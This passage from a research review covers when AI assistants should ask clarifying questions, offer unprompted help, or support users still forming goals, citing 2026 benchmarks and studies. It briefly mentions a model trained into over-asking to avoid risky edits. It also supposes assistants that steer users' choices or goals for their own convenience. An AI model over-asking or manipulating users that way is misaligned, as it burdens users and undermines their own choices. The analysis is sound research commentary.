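The models also differed in what they asked. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. When the prompt forced it to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions, including some it could have answered by reading the code. DeepSeek often asked for technical details that a user wouldn't know. An assistant booking dinner should similarly look up the restaurant's opening hours and keep its questions for things only the user knows.

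Current models are much better programmers, but missing information still holds them back. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 projects from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further contact. Li and colleagues tested two of their nine models under three conditions and counted the projects that passed every test:

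| Model | No contact with the client | Questions first | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions. The very low scores without contact are partly due to the test's design, because the hidden requirements could include how to start the program and what form its output should take. An agent could hardly guess these details, and a real client might not care about them.

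A system can also misunderstand the answer it gets. Li and colleagues had a separate run of each agent answer questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agent got 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements wrong even though the client had fully explained them.

SWE-Clar's instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so its results don't show whether current models would notice missing details themselves. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models from late 2025 incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user, but let the models decide whether to use it. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some of the tasks could be done without the missing information, so the ideal rate is below 100%, but Gemini evidently wasn't adjusting its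 behaviour to the task. It is unclear how often the newest models ask without encouragement. Training can also make a model ask too often, as when Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests an agent's questions more strictly. It removes three to five details from each task, and the simulated human answers only questions that directly target one of them, so a general question like "Is there anything else I should know?" goes unanswered.

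### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues also measured how much asking late reduces success. They supplied the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the model had asked. The table shows the share of short tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, where at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the user hasn't made clear what to produce, and a missing input means they haven't said which data to use.

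| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the task, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. In an example from the paper, an agent spends 30 actions building a table for the calendar quarter when the user meant the fiscal quarter. In the unscripted sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude 50%, which would usually be too late to ask about a missing goal.

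These curves are based on small samples, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information. Gulati and colleagues' data also contradict their conclusion that any kind of clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. In coding tasks with a missing rule, success was 0.68 when the rule arrived 90% of the way through and 0.56 when it never arrived.

### Offering help unasked

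A proactive assistant has to judge when a person would welcome an interruption. In a Google DeepMind study, *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large software company used an experimental text editor for a week. Each participant set up "partners", such as one that suggests evidence for weak claims, and described when each should offer a suggestion. When the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected text, a language model checked whether these conditions were met. If they were, a small tag with the partner's name appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it to read the suggestion.

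The editor made 1,100 offers, and participants ignored 58% of them.

| What prompted the offer | Ignored | Read | Had the AI write or edit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| The end of a sentence | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting text | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Offers made after a pause did worst. A person who pauses may be stuck or thinking, as Lumière's designers had found. Selecting a passage is closer to making a request. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish what a system can observe from what the situation means to the person, though they haven't tested their model.

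Participants had seen only a tag when they ignored an offer, so ignoring most of the offers doesn't mean that they disliked the suggestions. They rated the help 8.1 out of 10 on average and said the tags were easy to ignore. An unwanted offer does little harm when it is only a tag that fades. If that harm is 0.5 instead of 2 in Horvitz's calculation, an offer in the earlier example is worth making when there is just a 5% chance that the user wants it.

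Participants mostly preferred suggestions worded as questions, which left the decision to them. But one complained that a question is no help to someone who doesn't know what they have missed. The study had no comparison group, and Zhang and colleagues present it as exploratory, not as a test of whether the tool improves writing.

Some suggestions affected what the writers were trying to do. One participant valued prompts that made them consider whether their goal had changed. Another said that a connection the system had suggested became "kind of my idea".

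### When there is no goal to find yet

Asking helps if the user knows the answer. But Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often turn to an AI system before they know what they want. They begin with a vague idea and make it concrete by sketching, comparing and revising. A system that goes straight to a finished product makes decisions the user hasn't reached yet.

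The title refers to a Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. The scene is a slightly odd fit, since Mickey presumably knew he didn't want a flood and just hadn't told the broom when to stop. Jo and colleagues are more concerned with users who couldn't have given complete instructions. They describe three ways in which such interactions go wrong:

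- **Premature execution.** The system carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want. An assistant might book a restaurant while the user is still wondering whether to cook.
- **False satisfaction.** The user is pleased at the time, but the result works against their longer-term goals. A student who gets a full set of solutions has finished the homework and learned little.
- **Anchoring.** The system's first output limits what the user goes on to consider, much like the fixation that Subramonyam and colleagues described.

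Jo and colleagues argue that training a model to ask questions doesn't solve the problem of undecided users, because the training assumes a user who already knows the answers. In STaR-GATE, the simulated user has a fixed profile. In CollabLLM's document task, the simulated user is working towards an already published article. A model can learn from such users how to uncover a goal, but it gets no practice in helping someone form one. Newer tests have a similar limitation. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a programming task's requirements emerge over a long session, but the simulated user has task-specific goals from the start.

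Jo and colleagues wrote prompts about writing, studying and personal problems, and gave them to CollabLLM and STaR-GATE with and without background on the user. CollabLLM often produced a finished answer too early, while STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions. For example, when a user wanted help with a paragraph about a girl playing football, STaR-GATE asked which aspects of the user's background or social life would make it more meaningful.

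The published cases are more mixed than that summary suggests. In three of them, a user has trouble studying. Given only the prompt, CollabLLM asked sensible questions about the cause, and Jo and colleagues mostly approve of those questions. When it was also told that the user was a PhD student with depression, it listed study techniques instead of asking questions. The added information seems to have made the model more likely to answer, although it didn't show what was causing the problem. An assistant that stores a long history of its user might make the same mistake.

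These cases illustrate the argument but don't show how common the problem is. Jo and colleagues wrote the prompts, invented the users and judged the replies themselves, and the published cases include only one reply to each prompt. The two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so the cases are also weak evidence of how today's leading assistants behave.

### Matching the help to the stage of the work

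Jo and colleagues propose that a system should first work out how far the user has got:

1. Identify the kind of task, such as writing or coding, and the stages it usually goes through.
2. Infer the user's current stage from what they have produced so far and how definite their request is.
3. Choose a form of help that suits that stage. Someone still looking for an angle on an essay might get questions or a comparison of possible angles, while someone with a full outline might get a draft.
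4. When the user finishes a stage, infer the next one or ask.

The interface would show users which stage the system thinks they are in and let them go back. A developer would also decide how readily the system asks for more context, by minimising

E[M] + λC

Here E[M] is the expected harm from a response that doesn't fit the user's needs, C is the burden of asking, and λ is how heavily the developer weighs that burden. This is the trade-off Horvitz described, except that M also includes harm to the user's own thinking. Nobody yet knows how to measure M well, and Jo and colleagues haven't built the system.

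Even if a system could identify the user's stage of deliberation, it would still need to ask ordinary questions. "Book dinner for two on Friday" sounds like a request from someone who has finished deliberating, so the system would probably move straight to booking, even though the request leaves out that the guest is vegetarian.

The argument also combines two problems that call for different responses. A student who asks for solutions may know exactly what they want, which is to finish the homework. In Gabriel's terms, providing the solutions serves the student's intention but neglects their interests. Helping them learn instead might be right, but the system would then be overriding an intent the student has already formed. Jo and colleagues recognise that their approach could become paternalistic, and that a system may not be able to tell from a single request whether the person is a student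 or an engineer who just needs the result.

### Telling help from steering

When a user's goal takes shape during the conversation, a researcher can't compare the output with what the user wanted at the start, as they could if the goal were fixed. Comparing it with what the user wants at the end is too easy a test, because an assistant could pass by talking every user into whichever restaurant is easiest to book. Horvitz's calculation has the same weakness here, because it uses the probability that the user has a certain goal, and a persuasive system could raise that probability by changing the goal.

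*Reactive Writers* (Bhat and Naaman, 2026) cites experiments in which writing with AI changed the views people expressed and the opinions they held afterwards. But these changes don't prove that anyone was steered, since people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Jo and colleagues suggest measuring anchoring by how closely the user's final product resembles the system's early outputs. That measure can't distinguish helping the user from steering them either. A user who considers five restaurants and returns to the assistant's first suggestion gets the same score as one who accepted it without considering others.

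A better test would vary the first suggestion at random. Suppose undecided users are planning dinner, half of them with vegetarian guests, and the assistant first suggests a steakhouse to some and an Indian restaurant to others. The assistant has helped people find what suits them if their final choices depend mostly on the guests' diets, but it has steered them if those choices depend mostly on which restaurant it suggested first. Kunievsky and Evans made a similar comparison when they separated the effects of intent and phrasing on a model's answers.

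Such a test would have to focus on choices that matter, because it does no harm if the order of the options decides between two equally good tables. It would also need a comparison group who choose without the assistant. Otherwise, an assistant that showed everyone only steakhouses would appear to have no influence.

Researchers could also ask users later whether they still approve of the choice. Jo and colleagues' measure of false satisfaction does this by subtracting a later satisfaction rating from the one given at the time. If the user rates the booking 9 on Friday afternoon and 4 on Saturday, the score is 5. But later approval isn't conclusive, because people can come to see a system's suggestion as their own idea. Their approval would be stronger evidence if they first learned how the system chose its suggestions. Someone who was happy with the steakhouse might change their mind if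 they learned that the restaurant had paid for the recommendation.

An assistant that helped to form a user's intent would then be serving that intent if the user's choice depended more on their own circumstances than on the order of the suggestions, and if they would still endorse the choice knowing how the assistant had picked the options. None of the studies above applied both tests.

### Many requests are already settled

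The simplest objection to Jo and colleagues is that people often know what they want and would like the system to proceed without asking. Jo and colleagues themselves acknowledge that users prefer quick answers and low-effort prompts, and they criticize STaR-GATE for asking questions when the request is clear.

The claim that goals are often unformed is based partly on research showing that people write vague prompts. But a user with a definite goal can also write a vague prompt, like the one who forgot to mention the vegetarian guest. To find out how often people are undecided, researchers could ask them to write down what they want before they start, then compare that with what they want afterwards.

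How often users are undecided matters because checking burdens the user. Suppose the burden of confirming a decision is 2, and the harm to an undecided user of acting too early is 10. Checking every request is then worthwhile only if more than one user in five is undecided. For an irreversible purchase, the harm might be 100, and the threshold would fall to one in fifty. Jo and colleagues likewise expect the problem they describe to be more serious for agents that send emails or spend money than for chatbots.

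Users can also leave a decision open on purpose. Someone who says "you choose" has decided to let the assistant choose, and a series of questions about their taste in food would go against that wish. Jo and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect people to differ in which stages they want to handle themselves.

A single request may also contain all three gaps that Ram and colleagues distinguish. For Friday's dinner, the assistant could ask about the guest's diet, offer a few different restaurants that fit the answer, and pick a table without asking.
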